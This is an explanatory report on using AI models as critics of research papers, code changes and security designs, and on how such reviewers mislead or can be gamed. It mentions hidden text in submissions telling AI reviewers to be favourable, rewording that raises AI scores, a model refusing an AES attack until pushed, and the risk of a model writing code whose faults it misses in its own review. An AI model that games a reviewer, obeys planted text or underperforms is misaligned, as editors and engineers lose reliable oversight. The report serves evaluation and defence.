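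Castillo-Ramirez has checked a few dozen published papers in this way. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five reports. Some gave counterexamples to stated theorems, and he says he can check a concrete counterexample in a few minutes. With only five reports, the AI's true precision could still be below 60%, and he doesn't know how many mistakes it missed in the other papers.

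A model can also reveal errors by solving a problem independently and getting a different answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers that were first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors. Authors can check a calculation in their own paper the same way, by giving a model the question without their working. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and comparing the two derivations line by line shows where they diverge. If the answers agree, that is better evidence than a critic's approval, because a critic that reads the author's derivation may repeat its mistakes.

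### What to leave to the author and the editor

Turner distinguishes between helping an author improve a paper and helping an editor decide whether to publish it. Most of the evidence in favour of AI reviews concerns helping authors, and the evidence on publication decisions is much less favourable. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

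That comparison assumes that the 137 manuscripts were typical of the submissions. If they included a large share of the accepted papers, GPT-5's rate would be less strange. Even so, accepting nearly everything helps an editor as little as the constant demands for revision in Hamroun's test. AAAI also used GPT-5 but avoided this problem by not asking it for a verdict.

The following division gives each judgement to whoever can make it most reliably and answer for it.

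| Judgement | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a claim fail in some case? Do the numbers in the text match the tables? | The AI critic reports, and the author checks | Each report points to something specific |
| Is a reported error real, and how should the paper change? | The author | The author knows the work and is responsible for it |
| Is the work new, and what has the critic missed? | A human referee | Committee members at AAAI found the AI weak on both |
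| Has the author dealt with the serious objections? | The editor, with a referee if the author disputes one | The author has an interest in the answer |
| Is the paper important enough to publish? | The editor | Someone accountable has to decide what a field should read |

The best time for authors to use AI review is before submission. Turner describes how Paul Bloom, a journal editor, gave Claude a paper he had already sent to a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. The recommendation deserves little weight, but an author can judge whether the extra studies are needed.

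King and Worthington suggest that journals could make this step compulsory. A journal would publish an official prompt, and authors would revise their papers with its help. They would then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they still disagree with it. The editor would run a second review with a private prompt, call in human referees for hard cases, and make the decision.

The letter is useful because it shows the editor which objections are still in dispute. The final AI review is less useful, because an author who keeps revising until the critic raises no more objections may have fixed the errors or only reworded them so that the critic no longer detects them. A private prompt helps somewhat, but a different model would help more. The editor should also send human referees a sample of the papers that pass both reviews, because otherwise the journal would never learn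 what its critics miss.

Castillo-Ramirez proposes a lighter arrangement, in which journals offer an AI check at submission and referees examine only its concrete objections. He would also like each published paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which have been confirmed and which have been fixed. Many errors that specialists know about are never written down, so a newcomer can spend months building on a theorem that others in the field know is false.

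## Reviewing code and security designs

In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the shared codebase. A critic can review every pull request, but the same few people then have to read its comments. Although an author with one paper can spend an afternoon on a critic's reports, an engineer who gets a dozen comments a day will soon stop reading them if most are wrong.

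OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a code reviewer that uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside.

### Reading more than the change

Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the lines a change added or removed, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the problem may be elsewhere in the codebase. Suppose an engineer changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars. The new lines may be correct, but an invoicing program in another folder still treats the prices as dollars. A reviewer given only the changed lines will miss this. It may also warn that a value could be missing when code in another file ensures that it never is.

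When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's earlier critic, CriticGPT, could do neither. The newer reviewer still has to guess what the developer intended, and it often can't reproduce the full environment the program will run in.

### When a comment is worth an engineer's time

Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall, because engineers bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, and then it protects nothing. They wanted the reviewer to make only comments whose expected benefit exceeds their expected cost:

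value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, perhaps on an unnecessary edit. If a comment has probability p of being correct, checking it saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, or 70p − 15. This is zero when p is 15/70, about 21%. Checking a comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average, while checking one with a 10% chance loses 8.

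The break-even point depends heavily on the bug and on how hard the comment is to check. These examples keep the cost of a false alarm at 10 minutes:

| Comment | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to verify | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug, with an input that triggers it | 60 | 5 | 21% |
| An ordinary bug, with no example | 60 | 30 | 57% |
| A bug that would stop customers from paying | 600 | 5 | 2.5% |
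| A spelling mistake in a private notebook | 0 | 1 | Never worth making |

Verifying a comment can take much longer than five minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on her own old code looked wrong, and it took an hour's work to see that it was right. If a comment about an ordinary bug took 60 minutes to verify, it would save no time overall even if it were certain to be correct, and it would lose time if it were not. A critic that supplies a failing input or a short test therefore makes many more of its comments worth reading.

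A team should apply the formula to each comment rather than to the critic's average precision. Suppose a critic can make ten comments that are 80% likely to be correct, ten that are 30% likely and ten that are 10% likely. With the first set of time estimates, the first two groups would save 410 and 60 minutes on average, and the third would waste 80. If the critic makes all 30 comments, its precision is 40%, well above the break-even point, even though the last ten waste more time than they save and find only one more bug on average.

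Developers can adjust this threshold with ordinary instructions, asking for anything from only the most certain and serious problems to everything the model can find. They can also set it separately for each part of a codebase. A team might ask for every suspicion about its login system, but only for definite breakages in a prototype it will soon throw away.

### A different critic for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score code while it trains models to write it. No engineer reads those reports, so verifying them takes almost no human time and a false alarm does less harm. By the formula, even an unlikely error is then worth reporting, and Trębacz and colleagues prioritize recall. The training checks can also use extra information about the task's requirements, which a reviewer of real pull requests usually has to infer.

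A critic tuned for training models would give engineers too many false alarms, and one tuned for engineers would miss too many errors in training. An oversensitive critic can also harm training, because a model trained to satisfy it may become overly cautious or adopt a stilted style. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer that engineers see as a separate training task.

### What an edit proves

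The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms about AI-written code, or that people are less inclined to revise code they didn't write.

An edit shows that someone acted on the comment, but not that the original code was wrong. The author may have changed harmless code to end the discussion, or passed the comment to an AI agent that made the requested change. Nor does the lack of an edit show that the comment was wrong. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 383 AI code suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem another way. Other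 suggestions were unnecessary, clashed with a developer's preferences or had to wait for later work.

The ranking of rival AI code reviewers depends on what researchers measure. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked an AI comment as resolved in 341 open-source projects. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) instead used a language model to judge whether the final code addressed each comment. Zhao works for Cursor, which sells one of the ranked products.

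| Reviewer | Marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Judged to be addressed (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

The two studies also used different projects, which may explain some of the difference. But people can mark a comment as resolved with one click without changing anything, and they sometimes forget to mark it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that were still unresolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Zhao's description of all unaddressed comments as false positives therefore overstates how often the critics were wrong.

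Cursor checked the model's count of resolved bugs by asking the code's authors whether they had fixed them. A team that wants to know its critic's precision should also ask the authors whether each reported bug was real. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge comments found this hard to tell for code they didn't maintain.

### Spending less on each review

Finding a fault can take much less computation than writing the code. To measure this, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then gave a newer reviewer progressively less computation for reasoning. The newer reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used. More computation mostly reduced false alarms.

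However, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. A team whose code comes mostly from AI should therefore test a smaller budget on that code before switching to it. The reported results cover only problems that an earlier critic had found, so they can't measure how many problems both critics missed.

A model that both writes and reviews code might also learn to write code whose faults it misses in review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer usefully points out problems in AI-written and human-written code. They judged it similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the measure is indirect.

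### What other developers have found

Other companies also limit what engineers see. GitHub's reviewer makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub defends in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* by saying "Silence is better than noise". Anthropic's reviewer uses several AI agents that search for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A person decides whether to approve each change.

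Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating anyone, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some bad comments without marking them. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, which a team should add to the costs in the formula.

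Filtering out false alarms with a second model is hard. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise review comments that were plausible but wrong. About 36% of the comments were untrustworthy, yet Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each accepted 95% of all the comments. Even if every rejection was correct, each model caught at most one in seven of the untrustworthy comments. To refute such a comment, a model may have to trace how the code works across several files. This is a good reason to have the second model run the code and try to reproduce the reported bug, instead of only asking it whether the report sounds right.

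Asking for an explanation and a fix also gives people something concrete to check. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six recent models on reviewing short Python and Java programs. The models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the fault and fix it. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way.

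For 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the longer review would add about two false alarms and supply 9.2 fixes that pass the program's tests. At 15 minutes each, as before, two false alarms waste 30 minutes, so the longer review is worthwhile if each working fix saves more than about three minutes. With the most demanding tests, however, the share of fixes that passed fell from 93% to 85%.

The result changes if bugs are rare. If one program in 100 were buggy, the longer review would raise almost six false alarms for each real bug it found. Its precision would be about 15%, below the 21% break-even point. A critic that works well on rough drafts may therefore waste time on code that has already been carefully tested.

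Farrag's work also shows that wrong labels in a test can make a critic look worse than it is. With the original labels for these programs, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of the correct ones. But some of the programs labelled correct were faulty, including 79 that had passed Farrag's own first check of the labels.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Even if an AI critic helps each engineer, people may end up reading a smaller share of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

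The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up most of the difference with AI review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

These shares don't show how much the totals changed. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, the 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but only because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting. The median pull request also grew, from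 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, so these measures would miss security holes that nobody has found and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

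The findings come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but public projects show some of the same pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of pull requests written by AI agents had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in repositories run by AI developers and other large organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific people.

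He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how closely, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review. The value formula can help with that decision. A mistake in an internal dashboard might waste an hour, while one in the code that handles passwords could do far more harm than losing the afternoon a reviewer would spend checking it.

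### A weakness in a proposed security standard

A critic can also review a design before anyone builds on it. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to be secure even against quantum computers, and had entered it in a public competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In such competitions, experts try to break each other's designs, which is a form of red-teaming.

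HAWK had withstood two years of review when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Nobody had deployed the scheme, and attacking its larger versions is still impractical.

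Experts could confirm this result without trusting the model, because the attack runs from start to finish. Anyone can generate a secret key, run the attack on a small version of the scheme and see whether it recovers an equivalent key. The recovered key is a certificate in the sense used earlier. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in it, but they confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site.

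Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack is still far too slow for anyone to run, so people had to check the argument for it. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

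The HAWK attack built heavily on human work. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one with a colleague, believes they were one modest step short. A person reached similar results later the same week. The case is good evidence that a model can finish a search experts have begun, but weaker evidence that it could find a flaw where nobody had made progress.

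It also gives no estimate of how many flaws such a review would miss. In the AES project, the model first refused to try, then reported that there was nothing easy to find, and made progress only after the researcher insisted that it look for new ideas. During the work on HAWK, one AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Someone who commissions an AI review of a security design should therefore ask for a record of every attack the model tried and why it gave up on each, so that a specialist can decide which ones to try again.

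## How AI review misleads the people who use it

Most critiques are harder to test than the attack on HAWK, so readers usually have to decide how far to trust the AI critic. The critic's mistakes can depend on who wrote the work or how they worded it, and someone who reads one review at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

### Wording that changes the review

A paper can get a better AI review without containing better research. Ananya (2026) reported on this problem in the Science News magazine article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, and at least two research groups have measured it. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 60 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with no new experiments and no human checks of the rewrites. AI reviewers scored both versions. Across 24 combinations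 of instructions and models, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. This small increase could decide whether a paper near the cut-off is accepted, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a small part of a paper could be enough to raise its AI review scores. The effect carried over to another company's models but was weaker. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, so clearer writing does not fully explain the increase.

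Some authors have also hidden text in their submissions that tells AI reviewers to be favourable. Most conferences forbid this and reject any paper where they find it. An editor can check for it by comparing what the model receives with what a person sees on the page. Rewording is harder to police because it looks like ordinary editing and breaks no rule.

Honest authors can mislead an AI reviewer too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a bug in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, where every model approved the faulty code. A code comment and the description of the change explained what the code was supposed to do, and the models took this as evidence that it did so. In another case, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the standard of correctness and looked for errors elsewhere in the file. Across the test, the reviewers opened the buggy file in 95.6%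 of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

One remedy is to have the critic work out what the code does before it sees the author's description, but the evidence that this helps is slight. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Withholding the request from the critic raised a combined score for recall and precision by two to three points for two weaker models and made almost no difference for the strongest. Song did not test whether chance could explain these differences. A critic that never sees the request also can't detect that a requested feature is missing, so it needs to see the request on a second pass.

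When an AI reviews a paper, it helps to ignore the scores and read only the specific errors it reports. A counterexample to a theorem is valid however well written the abstract is. But persuasive wording may stop the AI reviewer from looking for the counterexample.

### Preferring AI work and familiar names

The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Someone who asks a model to choose between its draft and a colleague's may therefore get the worse one.

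This kind of bias is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared each AI judge's scores with a person's scores for the same answers, and then with scores from judges in other model families. After these adjustments, none of the three families tested favoured its own answers. All the answers came from AI, so the study can't show whether the judges would have preferred AI writing to human writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies that did find a preference for the judge's own family, including one that adjusted for quality. The bias probably varies with the models and the task.

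The rewriting experiment used only GPT models as rewriters, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with a preference for a model's own style. King and Worthington found no sign that style or length explained their own result, but they checked the reviews rather than the papers under review.

Asking the critic to list the errors in each draft is safer than asking it which draft is better, because a person can check the listed errors and then choose. This doesn't remove all the bias, since the critic may search less thoroughly for errors in the draft it would have picked, but the person no longer has to rely on an unexplained preference.

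Models may also favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. King and Worthington mention the concern that models have learned this bias from human writing. The usual remedy is to remove names, affiliations and acknowledgements before giving the model the paper. The model may still recognise a well-known preprint, or find it online if it can search the web. A journal can test for this bias by having the model review the same paper several times under a famous name and several times under an unknown one. The repeats are necessary because scores also vary by chance.

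### Errors that generator and critic both miss

Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

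Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Choosing an answer is also different from checking one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested checking directly on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to general knowledge. It measured how much more reliable the answers a checker accepts are than the model's answers overall. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

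Checkers helped least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. One reason may be that they had already checked their work while writing it. Qwen3 models did this unprompted in 96% of their answers, and Lu and colleagues suggest this leaves little for a second check by the same model to find.

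This may also help explain a poor result for code review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected 1,090 faulty changes that AI agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct version by the same model. Ten models then reviewed every change. The four Claude models and three Chinese ones accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty changes. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct changes. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

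In Farrag's test on short programs, models missed only about 1% of the buggy ones. The bugs in Cuadron and Gupta's test were probably much harder to find, because they were in larger projects and an agent had already missed them. A critic's recall on ordinary bugs is therefore a poor predictor of how many it will find in code that an AI agent has already tested.

#### Using a different model

Song's experiment gives some support to the common advice to use a different model as the critic. On work written by Claude, one review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews are also less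 reliable, because they don't include its original output.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) also suggests that a reviewer's ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed their own and each other's drafts. GPT-5.5's solutions improved most when Claude reviewed them, and improved less when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts. Neither model's reviews improved Claude's solutions.

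*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes requiring several independent agents to approve each change. This catches more errors, but it also blocks more correct changes. If three agents each reject 20% of correct changes, and do so independently, together they will block 49% of them. The agents may also make the same errors, even if they are substantially different systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, including one from a second company, and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places.

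People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose two models both answer yes when asked whether drug A is safer than drug B, and both answer yes when asked separately whether B is safer than A. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the models share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts such contradictions to find the minimum amount of error that models share. If both models consistently but wrongly rate A as safer, the method doesn't detect the error.

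*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for giving the critic something outside the code to check the code against. Suppose the law requires a shop to subtract discounts before adding tax, but its software subtracts them afterwards. If the whole program does this consistently, nothing in the code looks wrong. A critic with a written specification can find the error, provided the specification covers this rule and didn't come from the model that wrote the code.

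### How readers respond to clean reviews and false alarms

Suppose that 30 of 100 papers each contain one serious error, and that an AI critic finds 60% of these errors and raises no false alarms. It reports an error in 18 papers and gives the other 82 a clean review. Twelve of those 82, or about 15%, contain a serious error. A clean review therefore halves the risk, which is useful, but an editor who treats it as approval will publish all 12. If the critic finds only 20% of the errors, about 26% of the papers with clean reviews contain one, only slightly less than the 30% before review.

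AI comments influence people. Baumann and colleagues report that in a trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on a review then changed it. At AAAI-26, 14% of committee members said an AI review had changed their view. But people may not notice how a review has influenced them, and neither figure shows whether they changed their minds for good reasons. Contractors left invented bugs in CriticGPT's critiques, and a single AI adviser misled judges about COVID-19, which suggests that people's reasons aren't always good.

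For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a model they can use freely, or with a more structured form of AI help. Senior committee members rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. This should show whether AI makes reviews better. The organisers would have to plant errors in some of the papers to find out whether reviewers stop looking for problems the AI missed.

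#### Acting on errors that aren't there

False alarms do the most damage when someone acts on them. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, helpful reviews usually led to a small repair in a sound draft, while harmful ones led the writer to replace a working program with one that failed. The reviewer could not run the code, so it could not check whether the original worked.

Cuadron and Gupta found that a vague false alarm did much less harm. They told coding agents, without saying why, that some correct changes had failed verification. In about 98% of cases, the code still passed its tests after the needless repair. Rejecting one correct change in ten reduced the share of projects the agents completed by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of the correct changes cancelled most of the benefit of reporting real failures. A detailed false critique may do more harm than a bare rejection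 because it gives the agent something specific to change.

False alarms can also harm the people whose work is under review. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents tried to replicate the analysis, a third checked the results, and the audit reported several problems. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on a widely read blog, and Zucman objected strongly. The auditor had published no data or code, so readers had no practical way to check whether the problems were real. Anyone who publishes an AI critic's findings about someone else's work should first confirm them and ask the author for a reply, then include the calculation behind each finding.

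#### Asking for evidence and testing the readers

Requiring evidence for every claim makes false alarms easier to recognise, but people still have to check what the evidence shows. Farrag let a coding agent run the programs it was reviewing. The agent ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. This could show that the new version worked, but not that the original was faulty. The agent caught every buggy program but also rejected 18% of the correct ones. A useful test has to fail on the original code and show that the result differs from what the specification requires.

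Requiring evidence from the critic doesn't help reviewers find the errors it misses. To reduce over-reliance, reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. The critic's report can also include the share of planted errors it usually finds, so that readers don't take an empty list to mean that the AI has approved the work.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers rely too much on AI review by planting errors in their routine work. A journal whose referees have agreed to it could occasionally send them a paper with an added error and an AI review that misses it. If referees find 14 of 20 such errors without the AI review and only 8 of 20 with it, they are probably relying on it too much. The editor must tell them about the error afterwards and make sure it never reaches print. A software team should plant its errors in a copy of the code that nobody can release.

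### Revising until the critic has no objections

Now suppose the authors of the 18 papers in which the critic found errors revise them until it has no more objections. All 100 papers then have clean reviews, and the number that still contain a serious error depends on what the authors did:

| What the authors did about the 18 reported errors | Papers that still contain a serious error |
|---|---|
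| Corrected all of them | 12 of 100 |
| Corrected half and reworded the rest so that the critic missed them | 21 of 100 |
| Reworded all of them | 30 of 100 |

The editor sees the same 100 clean reviews in every case. In the first case, the process has worked well, although running the same critic again is unlikely to find many of the remaining 12 errors. In the last case, the editor learns nothing from a clean review, because the papers are as likely to contain errors as they were before the review.

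The rewriting experiment shows how the last case can happen. Baumann and colleagues gave the rewriting model the AI review along with the paper. Most of the model's changes were stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the results did not support. The revision could therefore raise a paper's score while adding errors. A conscientious author would do better than an unsupervised model, but an author with a deadline may be tempted to make whichever change satisfies the AI reviewer fastest.

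The authors' replies to the critic's objections can help an editor tell corrections from rewording. If the critic said that a comparison lacked a control group, the authors should be able to point to a new control group or a narrower conclusion. If they only added a sentence calling the comparison "suggestive", that may be an honest concession, but the editor should check whether the abstract still makes the original claim.

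Cuadron and Gupta found that coding agents submit their work once their own tests pass, although passing them barely reduces the chance that the work is wrong. Feedback from tests the agents had not written was more useful. When told only that verification had failed, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed changes at the first attempt and between 54% and 59% after eight attempts. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. Naming every test would let an agent write code that passes them without solving the problem, so a team should keep some tests back for the final check.

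An editor can hold back a critic in the same way, by running a model that the author has not used on that paper. If this second critic also finds 60% of serious errors, it would find about seven of the 12 that remain in the first case, or fewer if it tends to miss the same errors as the first critic. Wording that happened to get past the first critic is also less likely to get past the second, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of it will.

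An editor who suspects that polished wording is hiding errors from an AI critic can plant the same errors in a paper's first and final drafts and run the critic on both. If the critic finds noticeably fewer in the final draft, the new wording has made them harder to detect. One paper is too short to hold enough errors for a firm answer, so a journal would need to repeat the test on a dozen or more.

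## How much AI output people can check

Critics can produce more reports than people can read, and generators can leave people with far more work to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. They cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and one manuscript is 199 pages long.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt each, given to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this much computation costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. A model can therefore write a research paper in an afternoon, and a specialist may need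 days or weeks to check it.

### What OpenAI released

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in its notes of possible errors in the others and said that the amount of checking varied. The announcement does not mention human refereeing.

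The number of failures matters because a wrong proof can be mistaken for a right one. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems and 360 are right. If its own checks pass 95% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, it will publish 342 right proofs and 182 wrong ones. To keep wrong proofs below 1% of what it publishes, the checks would have to reject all but three of the 3,640 wrong ones. A model that often reports that it has no proof will write fewer wrong ones, so its checks can miss a larger share of them and still meet the same limit.

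A week before the release, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If a company runs such tests anyway, the group said, a mathematician who fully understands the resulting paper should submit it to a journal and give talks on it as usual. The group made separate recommendations for papers that nobody yet understands. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it.

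| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompt, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computation used |
| Supply a formal proof wherever possible | Supplied a complete one for 42% of the results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
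| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking at alternatives |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Outsiders who don't have access to the model can't test it on problems with known answers to measure how often it writes a convincing but wrong proof, so they have to judge each paper separately.

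### Why the known errors are a minimum

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. The three shared a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

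Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or 0.4%, and adding those that were repaired brings the total to 17, or 2.4%. These figures are a minimum, because they leave out faulty papers that nobody has caught. If readers had found half of the faulty papers by then, there were 34 in all, and if they had found a twentieth, there were 340. Nobody knows the share, because people report the errors they find but rarely report that they read a paper closely and found none.

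Readers also don't choose papers at random. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. Papers like these have a reader who already knows their main idea. A long paper in a small field may have no such reader for years, and a lack of reported errors would then be no evidence that it is correct.

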